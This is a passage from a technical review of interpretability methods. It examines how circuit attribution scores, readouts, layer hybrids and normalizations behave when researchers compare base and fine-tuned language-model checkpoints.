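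They chose tasks on which the model did badly at first. For example, accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 rose from 18.3% to around 80% with fine-tuning. Earlier work had mostly examined tasks that a model could already do, where fine-tuning might be expected to strengthen what was there.

"Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis" builds a circuit for each checkpoint from the 5% of connections with the highest absolute EAP-IG scores. From one checkpoint to the next, the share of connections that changed was two to three times the share of components that changed. The paper also compares the first and last circuits, keeping only connections above the 95th percentile of scores. Connections had entered and left mostly in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. The paper concludes that fine-tuning works mainly by reorganizing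 connections.

Uniform rescaling doesn't change which connections pass a percentile cut-off. But the method always keeps the same fraction of connections, so it can't show whether a circuit grew or shrank. Because the scores are absolute values, it also can't detect changes of sign.

The larger turnover among connections may partly reflect how the study counts components. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does. Suppose each component has 20 connections in the circuit, and random fluctuations remove a tenth of all connections between two checkpoints. The chance that a component loses all 20 is negligible, so connections would turn over faster than components even if fine-tuning had no particular effect on either.

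Wang, Hu and colleagues tested how much a circuit changes when the problems used to find it change. They altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, rebuilt the circuit for the same checkpoint, and calculated how many connections the two circuits shared. The pre-trained model's circuits were much more stable than those of a model with random weights, even though the pre-trained model got most answers wrong. Comparing the changes between checkpoints with the changes from altered problems in one checkpoint would show how much of the difference between checkpoints is due to training.

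The difference in accuracy is harder to deal with. On most tasks, the circuits captured more than 80% of each model's behaviour, by a measure based on KL divergence, both before and after fine-tuning. But before fine-tuning, the models' answers were largely wrong. Comparing the first and last circuits therefore mixes a change in how the model gets answers right with a change in how often it does. Zhang, Hao and colleagues' filter, which keeps only questions that both checkpoints solved, would remove this confound but leave few problems on the harder tasks.

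The strongest evidence that these changes in connections are meaningful comes from using them to guide training. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Wang, Hu and colleagues gave a higher rank to the five layers whose connections had changed most and a lower rank to the others. As a control, they gave the higher rank to five random layers instead, which kept the number of trained parameters the same. The table gives accuracy for the smaller of the two sizes they tested, averaged over five runs.

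| Task | Layers with the most change | Random layers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Sequences | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| Least common multiple | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Linear functions | 99.4% | 97.7% |

The average advantage is 4 percentage points. Noise alone would not produce this, so the score changes contain information about where extra trainable parameters help. That information may be coarse, because most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, and a rule that always favoured those layers might do nearly as well. The result also concerns whole layers, so it doesn't validate the change in any particular connection's score.

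### Circuits through pre-training

The 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues covers only pre-training, but its design avoids several of the objections to the later work. They used the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints each, and built circuits for models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks included the two-name prompts and the "greater-than" prompts. They kept the prompts, counterfactuals and metrics the same throughout.

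One published comparison searched for the smallest set of connections that recovered at least 80% of the full model's performance, instead of keeping a fixed number, so a circuit could grow or shrink. With the logit difference as the metric, a uniform rise in confidence also cancels out.

For the two tasks that used a difference in probabilities, the threshold does depend on the model's confidence. In a model with two possible answers and a logit difference of 2, a circuit needs 71% of the logit difference to recover 80% of the probability difference. If all the logits double, it needs only 51%, because the probabilities are close to 0 and 1. A circuit could therefore appear to shrink when only confidence had changed. Tigges and colleagues saw circuit sizes fluctuate considerably during training and found no clear pattern, but no one has shown that this effect caused the fluctuations.

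Tigges and colleagues found that individual heads can lose a role while the model keeps its ability. In Pythia-160M, one head became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped behaving like one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence such as "12" after "11", lost this behaviour just as another head showed more of it. The researchers identified these roles by testing what each head does, such as whether it attends to a name and copies it. A change in the scale of attribution scores could not by itself produce such a swap.

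They then tested whether the two-name procedure as a whole had changed. For each step, they used path patching to measure the effect of the heads thought to carry it out, and divided this by the effect of all the heads that could have influenced that step. The heads that write the final answer accounted for more than 70% of the possible effect, and the heads for earlier steps generally accounted for more than 50%. These shares stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

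This part of the study avoids most of the confounds in the later comparisons because the prompts are fixed, path patching has no gradient error, and a uniform change in the logits cancels in the ratio. The study also groups heads by role, so one Name Mover can replace another without affecting the result. The main weakness is that a ratio can stay the same when its numerator and denominator change together. Compensation by other heads could also alter both. A stable share is therefore good evidence that the same kinds of head still accounted for most of the effect, but weaker evidence that they produced it in the same way.

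## Experiments that run two checkpoints through a common output layer

Fine-tuning can change what a head writes, and it can also change the output direction $d$ that turns the write into a score. Scoring both checkpoints with the same readout removes the second change. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, show what such a comparison separates. For a token with unembedding row $w$ and a normalized final stream $h$, the change in the logit between two checkpoints is

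$$\Delta \ell = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

The logit can change because the residual stream changed, the readout changed, or the two changed together. Head scores computed through the readout have the same ambiguity, as He et al. point out. The invented scores below give a Name Mover head's direct logit attribution (DLA) for every pairing of head output and readout.

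| | Base readout | Fine-tuned readout |
|---|---|---|
| Base head output | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuned head output | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The score rises by 0.6 when each checkpoint uses its own readout, but by only 0.2 when both use the base readout and 0.3 when both use the fine-tuned readout. The 0.1 difference between the two shared-readout results is the joint term, so computing the score with both readouts shows how much the choice of readout matters.

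A common readout cancels any change in confidence that training made through the unembedding or the final gains, but not a change in the normalization scale, because each stream is still divided by its own $\sigma$. A researcher can also use one $\sigma$ for both checkpoints, but then the scores no longer add up to each model's actual logit difference.

Unlike ordinary DLA, the method also assumes that both residual streams use the same directions for the same things. A function-preserving rotation of one checkpoint's stream doesn't change its DLA scores under its own readout. Under a common readout, however, the rotated Name Mover could score zero, because it would no longer write along the direction that the other checkpoint uses for "Mary" over "John".

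### Whether two checkpoints use the same directions

This assumption is risky early in pretraining. He and colleagues tested Pythia-1B after 1,000 training steps on phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". The model scored the correct verb higher on 80.0% of prompts with its own unembedding and on 92.5% with the unembedding from the end of training. When they rotated the final unembedding to match the early one as closely as possible before using it, accuracy fell to 56.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rotation may have removed a mismatch that happened to help, or it may have fitted the vocabulary as a whole but these verbs poorly. In either case, a score for one pair of words can depend heavily on how a researcher aligns the two checkpoints.

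Pythia's unembedding reorganized most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or after roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. Tigges et al. saw a head in Pythia-160M become a Name Mover at about 4 billion tokens. He et al. list that study among those whose head scores pass through the readout, so part of the apparent timing could come from the unembedding. The head's loss of that role at 30 billion tokens is harder to explain this way, because after the reorganization each checkpoint's own unembedding, or a neighbouring checkpoint's, decoded its states best.

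A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, and nothing in its training rewards rotating the whole residual stream, so shared directions are more plausible. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) provides some support. A tuned lens predicts the model's final output from earlier layers, using a learned linear map and constant for each layer to convert the residual stream into a form the unembedding can decode. The researchers trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. Compared with a lens trained on Vicuna itself, the transferred lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's final output was at worst 0.3 bits per byte higher on general text, and not significantly different on chat conversations. But the transferred lens used Vicuna's own unembedding, so this test doesn't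 show that LLaMA's unembedding would decode Vicuna's residual stream correctly.

*Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) exchanged embeddings between checkpoints. The token embeddings of Mistral-7B-Instruct had an average cosine similarity of 0.986 with the base model's, and the Instruct model scored higher on a conversation benchmark with the base embeddings than with its own. But a benchmark score is a coarse test. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.986 differ by about 17% of that length. If $d$ changed by that much, the score of a head whose output has a cosine of 0.2 with $d$ could change by up to 84%.

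*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports the most direct swap of a post-trained model's readout. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and measured how well their answers separated the two. This sensitivity is zero at chance and negative if the model ranks the texts the wrong way round. The test combined parts of the base and supervised fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, two openly documented model families. Exchanging only the input embedding, or only the final normalization and unembedding, changed sensitivity by 0.05 or less in 15 of 16 cases. But sensitivity depends only on how the answers rank the texts, so the test would not detect a readout that doubled every logit.

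Other measurements by Laubrock are less reassuring for DLA. In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, the base and post-trained checkpoints had very similar activations at the text tokens (at least 0.97, where 1 is identical), but at the last position, where the model forms its answer, the similarity was as low as 0.44. Linear classifiers gave a similar result across six model families. A classifier trained on one checkpoint worked almost as well on the other at the text tokens, but at the last position it lost an average of 0.7 to 1.9 points of sensitivity in the upper third of the network.

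DLA scores late heads at this position. The similarity measure ignores rotations, so a rotated stream alone can't explain the low values. The models must also arrange the prompts differently there, which may be a real effect of training that a comparison should detect. Still, DLA relies most on the models sharing directions at this position, where it is least certain that they do.

### Early layers from one checkpoint and late layers from another

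A common readout also lets researchers compare hybrids of two checkpoints. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) used hybrids to test whether the late layers of a fine-tuned model, the descendant, keep their learned effect when they receive the base model's activations. Zhou cut both models at about 60% of their depth. The early layers produce a residual stream at the cut, $U_B$ in the base model and $U_D$ in the descendant, and either stream can be passed to either model's late layers, $L_B$ or $L_D$. Two of the four combinations are hybrids, and the other two are the original models with the shared readout.

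To choose a token to score, Zhou let both models continue the same prompt with their top choices until they first disagreed. The score $Y$ is the logit of the descendant's choice, $t^+$, minus the logit of the base model's choice, $t^-$:

$$Y(U,L) = \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^+) - \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^-)$$

Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's has one effect after base input and another after descendant input:

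$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B,L_D) - Y(U_B,L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D,L_D) - Y(U_D,L_B)$$

Their difference is the interaction:

$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$$

If $C$ is zero, the late layers' learned change works equally well on either input. If $C$ is positive, the change works better after the descendant's own early layers. Rearranging the terms shows that $C$ is also the extra effect of the early layers' change when the descendant's late layers follow, so any dependence is mutual.

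All four combinations used the descendant's final normalization and unembedding. The late layers recomputed their attention keys and values from the inserted stream at every position. As a check on the code, inserting a model's own stream reproduced its normal logits exactly.

Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 prompts about conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the descendant's late layers added 2.439 logits after descendant input and 0.759, less than a third as much, after base input. The difference between these effects, the interaction, was 1.680 logits (95% confidence interval 1.603 to 1.757) and was positive in every pair. The late layers made the descendant's token the top prediction in 22.3% of cases after base input and 51.3% after descendant input.

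Zhou scored only tokens on which the models disagreed, so these figures don't describe an average token. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large. The next table shows how the interaction depended on the readout, the alignment and the position of the cut.

| Condition | Interaction in logits |
|---|---|
| Descendant's readout | 1.680 |
| Base model's readout | 1.704 |
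| Held-out prompts, before rotation | 1.609 |
| Held-out prompts, after rotation | 1.615 |
| Cut at 40% of depth | 1.667 |
| Cut at 80% of depth | 1.146 |
| Only the last block replaced | 0.340 |

Switching the readout changed the interaction by less than 2%. For the alignment check, Zhou used half of each pair's prompts to fit the rotation that best matched the two models' streams, then tested it on the other half. The rotation made almost no difference, whereas He and colleagues' pretraining test showed a large drop. Therefore, neither a changed unembedding nor a global rotation can explain the interaction in these models. The rotation check could still miss a change in a few directions that matter to a particular head, because one rotation must fit the entire stream.

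Agreement between readouts on $C$ also doesn't imply agreement on a single head's DLA. If the readout direction changes by $\delta$, the interaction changes by

$$\delta \cdot (h_{DD} - h_{DB} - h_{BD} + h_{BB})$$

where $h_{DB}$ is the normalized final stream for descendant input and base late layers, and likewise for the others. Anything that appears equally in all four streams cancels. For example, a head might write the same vector in every combination and score 1.2 with the base readout but 1.7 with the descendant's. All four values of $Y$ would then rise by 0.5. Both replacement effects and the interaction would stay the same, although the head's DLA had risen by 42%. Checking for this requires scoring each head with both readouts.

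Another weakness of hybrids is that nobody trains or uses them. Late layers may work badly on unfamiliar activations for reasons unrelated to the learned change, which could explain part of the low figure of 0.759. Laubrock found hybrids that behaved like neither parent. On summaries of textbook chapters, the base version of Apertus had a sensitivity of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. Replacing the base model's first eight layers with the fine-tuned ones gave −0.50, while replacing only the first layer gave 0.73.

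Swapping layers doesn't always have such effects. On factual statements, where both checkpoints performed about equally well, all the hybrids stayed within or close to the parents' range. But the models performed well above chance on those statements and near chance on the summaries, which made the summary results easier to disturb. Building hybrids in both directions and at many cuts, as *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) does for speech models, makes an odd result at one cut easier to notice.

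### OpenMath2 and Tulu Final

A model's late layers don't always depend on its own early layers. Zhou compared seven models derived from Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts, with the cut at layer 19 of 32. Three are checkpoints from successive stages of the Tulu post-training recipe, which goes from supervised fine-tuning to preference training (DPO) to reinforcement learning.

| Descendant | Interaction in logits |
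|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 1.391 |
| Meta's Instruct model | 1.570 |
| Hermes-3 | 1.646 |
| Tulu, after DPO | 1.732 |
| Tulu Final | 2.202 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.430 logits when given the base model's activations and 3.275 when given OpenMath2's own, so they worked about equally well on both. Tulu Final's late layers were much more effective on activations from Tulu's own early layers than on the base model's. A large rise in late-head scores could therefore come from a change in the late layers that works by itself, as in OpenMath2, or from one that needs altered input, as in Tulu Final. Scores from the two original checkpoints can't distinguish these cases.

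The contrast between the two ends of the table is more certain than the exact order. Zhou scored each descendant with its own readout, so the interaction also grows with the scale of a model's logits. Differences in scale can't change the interaction's sign, but they could put Tulu Final above Meta's model. Dividing $C$ by $\Delta_D$ removes this scale factor. The result is about 0.69 for the averages over the five pairs and −0.05 for OpenMath2 on mathematics.

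Further training doesn't necessarily create an interaction. Zhou also trained the base model on more code or biomedical text, and it became better at predicting that kind of text, but the interactions on the common prompts were only −0.002 and 0.018, respectively. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction rose to 0.283, so a comparison on unrelated prompts can miss an interaction.

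The released models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the dependence, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment with pairs of fine-tuned models. Both models in a pair learned to give the same answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text, but one learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to invented codes such as "::DAX::". When both models used the base model's readout, the interaction was 5.564 logits higher for the codes than for the instructions in Qwen3-4B and 4.181 higher in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference was positive in all six pairs of training runs.

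The size of the difference depends partly on which token is used for comparison. When only the correct token's logit was used, the difference fell to 2.152 in Qwen but stayed almost the same in Llama, at 4.129. In two of the three Llama runs, the interaction for the codes was still negative, so learning a new code doesn't always make the late layers depend on their own early layers. The experiment does show that two models can learn the same answers but divide the work between early and late layers differently.

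### Late heads whose inputs change

A late head's score can rise even if training never touches its weights. Take a Name Mover that adds 2 logits when it attends only to "Mary" and subtracts 2 when it attends only to "John". With 80% of its attention on "Mary" and 20% on "John", its DLA is

$$2 \times 0.80 - 2 \times 0.20 = 1.2$$

If fine-tuning strengthens the earlier S-Inhibition heads, the Name Mover may put 95% of its attention on "Mary" and 5% on "John", which raises its DLA to 1.8. A common readout gives the same rise, and exact patching may show one too, because the head does contribute more. But the rise comes from the change in the earlier heads, so it would be wrong to conclude that training changed this one.

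Laubrock found a case in which the output changed even though the late weights stayed fixed. Supervised fine-tuning lowered OLMo 2's sensitivity on the textbook summaries from −0.12 to −0.50. A hybrid with the first six layers from the fine-tuned model and the 26 later layers from the base model scored −0.48, so the early layers' weights were enough to produce nearly all of the drop. On short chat messages, where fine-tuning raised sensitivity, the first eight fine-tuned layers had no such effect, and most of the rise required the first 16.

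The weights in late layers also matter, but their effect depends on the rest of the model. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) swapped only MLP layers between base and instruction-tuned models and measured how far the late layers' predictions were from each model's final prediction. Putting the tuned late MLPs into the base model increased this distance by 0.34 nats, while putting the base late MLPs into the tuned model reduced it by 0.51 nats. Random changes of matched size had almost no effect, so disturbing the late layers does not by itself explain the result.

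The four-combination design also works for a single head. Let $s(U,W)$ be the head's DLA with input $U$ and weights $W$, using the same $d$ and $\sigma$ throughout. Applying the base head's weights to the descendant's saved activations gives $s(U_D,W_B)$. In the Name Mover example this is 1.8, the same as the descendant's own score, so the whole rise comes from the input. A value of 1.2 would mean the rise required the new weights. The opposite pairing, $s(U_B,W_D)$, shows whether the new weights alone would have produced the rise.

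This calculation takes little compute because it doesn't rerun the later layers, and it gives unfamiliar activations to only one head. It can also separate the head's query, which comes from the last position, from the keys and values of earlier words. Laubrock's results suggest that this distinction matters. From layer 14 onward, swapping the text's activations between checkpoints did not affect the judgments of the summaries, but swapping the activations of the question and answer cue after the text transferred the difference between the models.

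## Normalizations tested against changes whose effect is known

Hybrids and common readouts require both models' weights and some extra code. It is simpler to divide each head's score by a total, or replace it with a rank, before comparing checkpoints. We can test these normalizations on the changes worked out earlier. Several of those changes leave a head's role untouched, so a good normalized score should stay the same under them, but it should still change when the role grows.

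### Shares of the logit difference

The DLA scores of all components add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant, so each head's score is a share of that total. The Name Mover in the first example supplies 1.2 of 3.6, or one third. That share stays the same if all the logits double, if the shared normalization scale rises, or if someone rescales the whole residual stream and uses raw projections.

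Dividing each head's score by the total fails when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose three heads contribute +5, −4 and +1. The total is 2, so the first head's share is 2.5. If fine-tuning strengthens only the opposing head, to −4.5, the total falls to 1.5 and the first head's share rises to 3.33, although its own score is still 5. If the opposing head reaches −6, the total is zero and the share is undefined. If it reaches −7, the first head's share is −5, so a head that still favours "Mary" appears to oppose it.

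Cancellation on this scale is common. In Oskin's median case, supporting contributions total 8 and opposing contributions total 7, which leaves a net of 1. If the opposing contributions grow by 5%, the net falls to 0.65 and every unchanged component's share of the net rises by 54%.

Division can't rescue single-token scores from a vector added to every unembedding row, because the vector changes each head's score by a different amount.

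### Shares of the clean-to-corrupted gap

For patching, the usual denominator is the gap between the original ("clean") prompt and the counterfactual ("corrupted") one. *Beyond Patching* writes it as

$$G = \Delta(\text{clean}) - \Delta(\text{corrupted})$$

with the same two answer tokens in both terms. If the logit difference is 3.6 on the clean prompt and −3.6 on the corrupted one, the gap is 7.2, and a head whose replacement lowers the logit difference by 2.4 accounts for one third of it. Logit scaling cancels, as do constants that are the same on both prompts. A raised normalization scale cancels only if it rises equally on both. If it rises from 10 to 12 on the clean prompt alone, the gap falls to 6.6 and the head's effect to 2.0, so its share drops from 33% to 30%.

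Exact patching effects generally don't add up to the gap. An S-Inhibition head and the Name Mover that depends on it can each account for most of the gap, because patching either one breaks the same chain. Tan and colleagues likewise show that their control scores don't sum to one in networks with a residual stream. "Accounts for 34% of the gap" therefore describes the effect of one replacement, and the other heads don't necessarily supply the remaining 66%.

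A gradient method can have scores that do add up. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, score connections by their conductance. They blend the two prompts in $K$ steps, as EAP-IG does, but multiply each gradient by the change in the activation $a$ during that step:

$$I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

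EAP-IG instead multiplies the average gradient by the total change. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1, and the gradient is 2 during the first step and 0 during the second. Conductance gives 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8, which is the actual change in the metric, while EAP-IG gives 1 × 1 = 1. If a set of connections together carries the whole signal, their conductances sum to the gap, apart from the error of using finitely many steps, so dividing each conductance by the gap gives that connection's true share.

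All of these ratios are unreliable when the gap in the denominator is small. Wu and colleagues measured a circuit's error as the difference between its gap and the full model's, divided by the full model's gap. On one prompt the error was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one. Extreme values occurred mostly on prompts where the full model's gap was close to zero. The undivided error tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the circuits had not failed badly there.

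The order of averaging and dividing can greatly change a normalized score. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic errors, divides a circuit's logit difference by the full model's on each prompt pair and then averages the ratios. Consider two pairs on which a head's effects are 1 and 0.5 and the gaps used to normalize them are 4 and 0.1. The average of the ratios is 262%, while the ratio of the averages is 37%. If the small gap grows to 0.2 after fine-tuning and nothing else changes, the average of the ratios falls to 138%, but the ratio of the averages falls only to 36%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the order also changed the measured quality of the two-name circuit in GPT-2 small, and that scores on single prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. It is safer to average before dividing and report the spread across prompts separately.

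Some code also clips ratios to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide a reversal. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports an isolated circuit in Llama-3.2-1B with a logit difference of −0.57, against 1.69 for the full model. The signed ratio was −0.35, and clipping would have made it 0.

Even without these problems, a share can depend on the size of the total. Wu and colleagues compared prompts within a single checkpoint, using a difference in probabilities as the metric. On prompts where this difference was larger, the top connections' scores grew more than the rest, so they made up a larger share of the total. The trend held in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks. If fine-tuning increases the difference, the leading heads' shares may rise just as they would have on an easier prompt before fine-tuning. To check, a researcher can compare the fine-tuned model with the base model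 on prompts where the base model's difference was already that large.

### Dividing by the sum of absolute scores

Dividing by the sum of absolute values prevents cancellation from bringing the denominator close to zero. For contributions of +5, −4 and +1, the sum is 10 and the first head's share is 50%. When the opposing head's contribution changes to −4.5, the share falls only to 47.6%, a much smaller error than the jump from 2.5 to 3.33 when dividing by the signed sum.

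Write-and-erase pairs reverse this advantage. Suppose every component in the first example has a positive score, so the Name Mover's share is 1.2 of 3.6, or one third, by either method. Fine-tuning then makes one head write a vector worth 3 logits and a later head erase it. The logit difference is still 3.6, so the Name Mover's share of it is unchanged. But the sum of absolute scores can grow to as much as 9.6, which would cut the Name Mover's share to 12.5%. Activation patching mostly avoids this problem.

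The sum also depends on how finely one divides the model. If the heads with +5 and −4 are in the same layer, scoring whole layers combines them into a single +1, and the absolute sum falls from 10 to 2. This normalization is therefore usable only when both checkpoints have the same list of components.

### Ranks and percentiles

Ranks do not change when every score is multiplied by the same positive number. They are therefore unaffected by logit scaling, but they also cannot show real uniform growth. If all the heads that write the answer began writing it twice as strongly, and the embedding contributed little, the logit difference would roughly double and every rank would stay the same.

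Ranks also reflect score changes unevenly. A Name Mover in first place stays there whether its score rises from 1.2 to 1.3 or to 12. Near the bottom of the list, where dozens of heads have scores close to zero, a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 can move a head many places. A percentile cut-off has the same properties.

The components that pass the cut-off can change without a change in function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) built circuits from different bands of inputs to one task, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and tested each circuit on the other bands. Circuits did only slightly better on their own band than on the others. Even for the smallest EAP-IG circuits that kept half the full model's accuracy, the advantage was between 0.8 and 4.6 percentage points. Different sets of connections can do nearly the same job within one checkpoint, so different sets in two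 checkpoints are weak evidence of a new mechanism.

### The symmetric index

Some studies compare a head with its own earlier score. The symmetric index is

$$E = \frac{s_{\text{post}} - s_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{post}} + s_{\text{pre}}}$$

For positive scores it runs from −1, for a head that disappears, to 1, for a head that is new. The index removes no shared change by itself. If all the logits double, every head gets

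$$\frac{2s - s}{2s + s} = \frac{1}{3}$$

and the whole model seems to have strengthened. Mixed signs break the index altogether: a head that goes from −1 to +1.5 scores 5, and one that goes from −1 to +1 has a denominator of zero.

It also gives higher scores to changes from small starting values. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 scores 0.82, while a rise from 1.2 to 1.8 scores 0.2. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) ran into a similar problem. The study edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compared the features active before and after each edit. Its index divides the change in a feature's activation by the larger of the two activations. The index was at its limit of 1 or −1 for nearly every feature ranked, so it hardly helped to order them.

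Park and colleagues normalize importance across the whole model before computing the index. This removes the 1/3 error, but it also makes growth in one component look like decline in the others. Suppose three components have importances of 4, 3 and 3, and the first doubles to 8. The shares of the other two fall from 30% to 21%, which gives each an index of −0.17 although neither changed. In their EAP-IG analysis of heads, Park and colleagues leave rescaling between models optional. They argue that rankings are robust without it, but a fixed cut-off like the one they use is not.

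### The relative indirect effect

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use a related ratio to follow individual features through pretraining. They train a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints at once, on the middle layer of models with about 1 billion parameters. For each checkpoint they estimate the indirect effect (IE) of a feature: how much setting it to zero would change

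$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$$

on subject-verb agreement. An example is "The farmer", which should continue with "is" and not "are". They estimate the effect by averaging gradients over ten points and set average effects below 0.1 to zero. The relative indirect effect of a feature in checkpoints 1 and 2 is then

$$\text{RelIE} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_2|}{|\mathrm{IE}_1| + |\mathrm{IE}_2|}$$

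In comparisons of two checkpoints, features below 0.3 count as belonging to the earlier checkpoint, those above 0.7 as belonging to the later one, and the rest as shared. With three checkpoints, each gets its own share of the sum.

To validate RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues zeroed, one at a time, the ten features with the largest estimated effects on each of four agreement tasks. They then compared RelIE with the measured ratio of effects in the two checkpoints. The average rank correlation was 0.945 for Pythia-1B and 0.952 for OLMo-1B. A simpler score, which compares the lengths of a feature's output vectors in the crosscoder, had average correlations of 0.787 and 0.843. The simpler score did better in one of the six pairs of checkpoints, OLMo after 4 billion and 33 billion tokens, where its correlation was 0.941 and RelIE's was 0.915.

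This test shows that the gradient estimates rank the features nearly correctly, but not that the scores are comparable between checkpoints. RelIE always rises with $|\mathrm{IE}_2|/|\mathrm{IE}_1|$, so perfect estimates would give a correlation of 1 whatever else had changed. The metric $m$ is the logit difference with its sign reversed, because the softmax denominator cancels. Doubling the later checkpoint's logits would therefore double both its estimated and measured effects, leave the correlation unchanged, and move the RelIE of a feature with equal effects at both checkpoints from 0.5 to 0.67.

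Crossing the 0.7 cut-off requires a factor of 2.33. Logit differences in Gemma2-2B were roughly estimated to grow 2.4-fold after instruction tuning, enough to make every equally used feature look specific to the later checkpoint. Pretraining can produce larger factors. Pythia-1B went from near-chance agreement to above 90% accuracy between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, so its logit differences presumably grew a great deal.

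The threshold of 0.1 also introduces error, giving a feature with effects of 0.09 and 0.11 a RelIE of 1 instead of 0.55. Taking absolute values hides changes of sign, so a feature that goes from +0.4 to −0.4 counts as perfectly shared. Dividing each effect by its checkpoint's clean-to-corrupted gap, keeping the sign, and dropping features that are small in both checkpoints would address these problems. For positive effects, RelIE is $(1+E)/2$, so the same fixes apply to the symmetric index.

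Scores based on crosscoder activations also need a correction for the length of the residual stream. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied student models that learn from a teacher's corrections to their own answers. A crosscoder feature counts as active only above a fixed threshold, so a longer stream would activate more features. They therefore rescaled each checkpoint's activations to the average length before training. After this correction, over 98% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20% in all three settings. One feature that fires on "Wait" became active 35% less often, but a share based on the lengths of the features' output vectors would have missed this change because those lengths hardly differed between the checkpoints.

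### How far scores move when nothing relevant has changed

Normalization removes changes of scale, but estimates of the same quantity will still vary between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small by patching every connection exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's score was typically about half its mean, but with EAP it often exceeded the mean.

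A researcher who uses separate prompt samples for two checkpoints and wants a 10% change to equal two standard errors needs roughly 200 prompts per checkpoint if the standard deviation is half the mean, and roughly 800 if it equals the mean. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints usually requires fewer, because a prompt that gives a head a high score in one checkpoint tends to do so in the other.

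Selecting a circuit magnifies the noise. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resamples of each dataset, with replacement, and built a circuit from each with EAP-IG. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.561, which for circuits of equal size means that 28% of each circuit's connections were missing from the other. The same overlap between circuits from before and after training would not be evidence that training changed anything.

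The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. In theory, resampling should disturb an average about as much as drawing the same number of fresh prompts, so the tests may have differed in some other way, such as dataset size. Llama-3.2-1B was about equally unstable before and after instruction tuning. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

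Part of the instability may come from circuits that never captured the behaviour. On two-name prompts, one comparison of settings in the instruction-tuned Llama produced circuits of 3 to 12 connections that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Better scores also help. When Wu and colleagues compared circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts, those based on conductance overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

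The mix of sentence templates has to stay fixed across checkpoints. Wu and colleagues found two groups of agreement templates whose circuits in GPT-2 small shared almost no connections. If the proportions of the two groups changed between checkpoints, the circuit could appear to have reorganized.

Pairing measurements by seed makes small differences easier to detect. Tan and colleagues measured how strongly control over different tasks is concentrated in the same components, and compared the results with and without their regularizer on each of seven probe seeds. Multiplying all the scores by one number doesn't affect this measure. With the regularizer, it fell by 15.5 points on average, but on only six of the seven seeds. A version that also ignores differences in size between tasks fell less, by 7.6 points, but more consistently, on all seven seeds.

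Resampling prompts doesn't show how much scores move because of training unrelated to the behaviour. Friedman and Song addressed this with control prompts that their edits should not affect. For the Eiffel Tower edit, these would be prompts about other things in Paris. They measured how far feature activations moved on the control prompts and took the 99th percentile as a floor. Without the floor, across 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the edited model's graph counted as newly appeared and 27.2% of those in the original graph counted as disappeared. With the floor, the figures were 14.0% and 3.2%.

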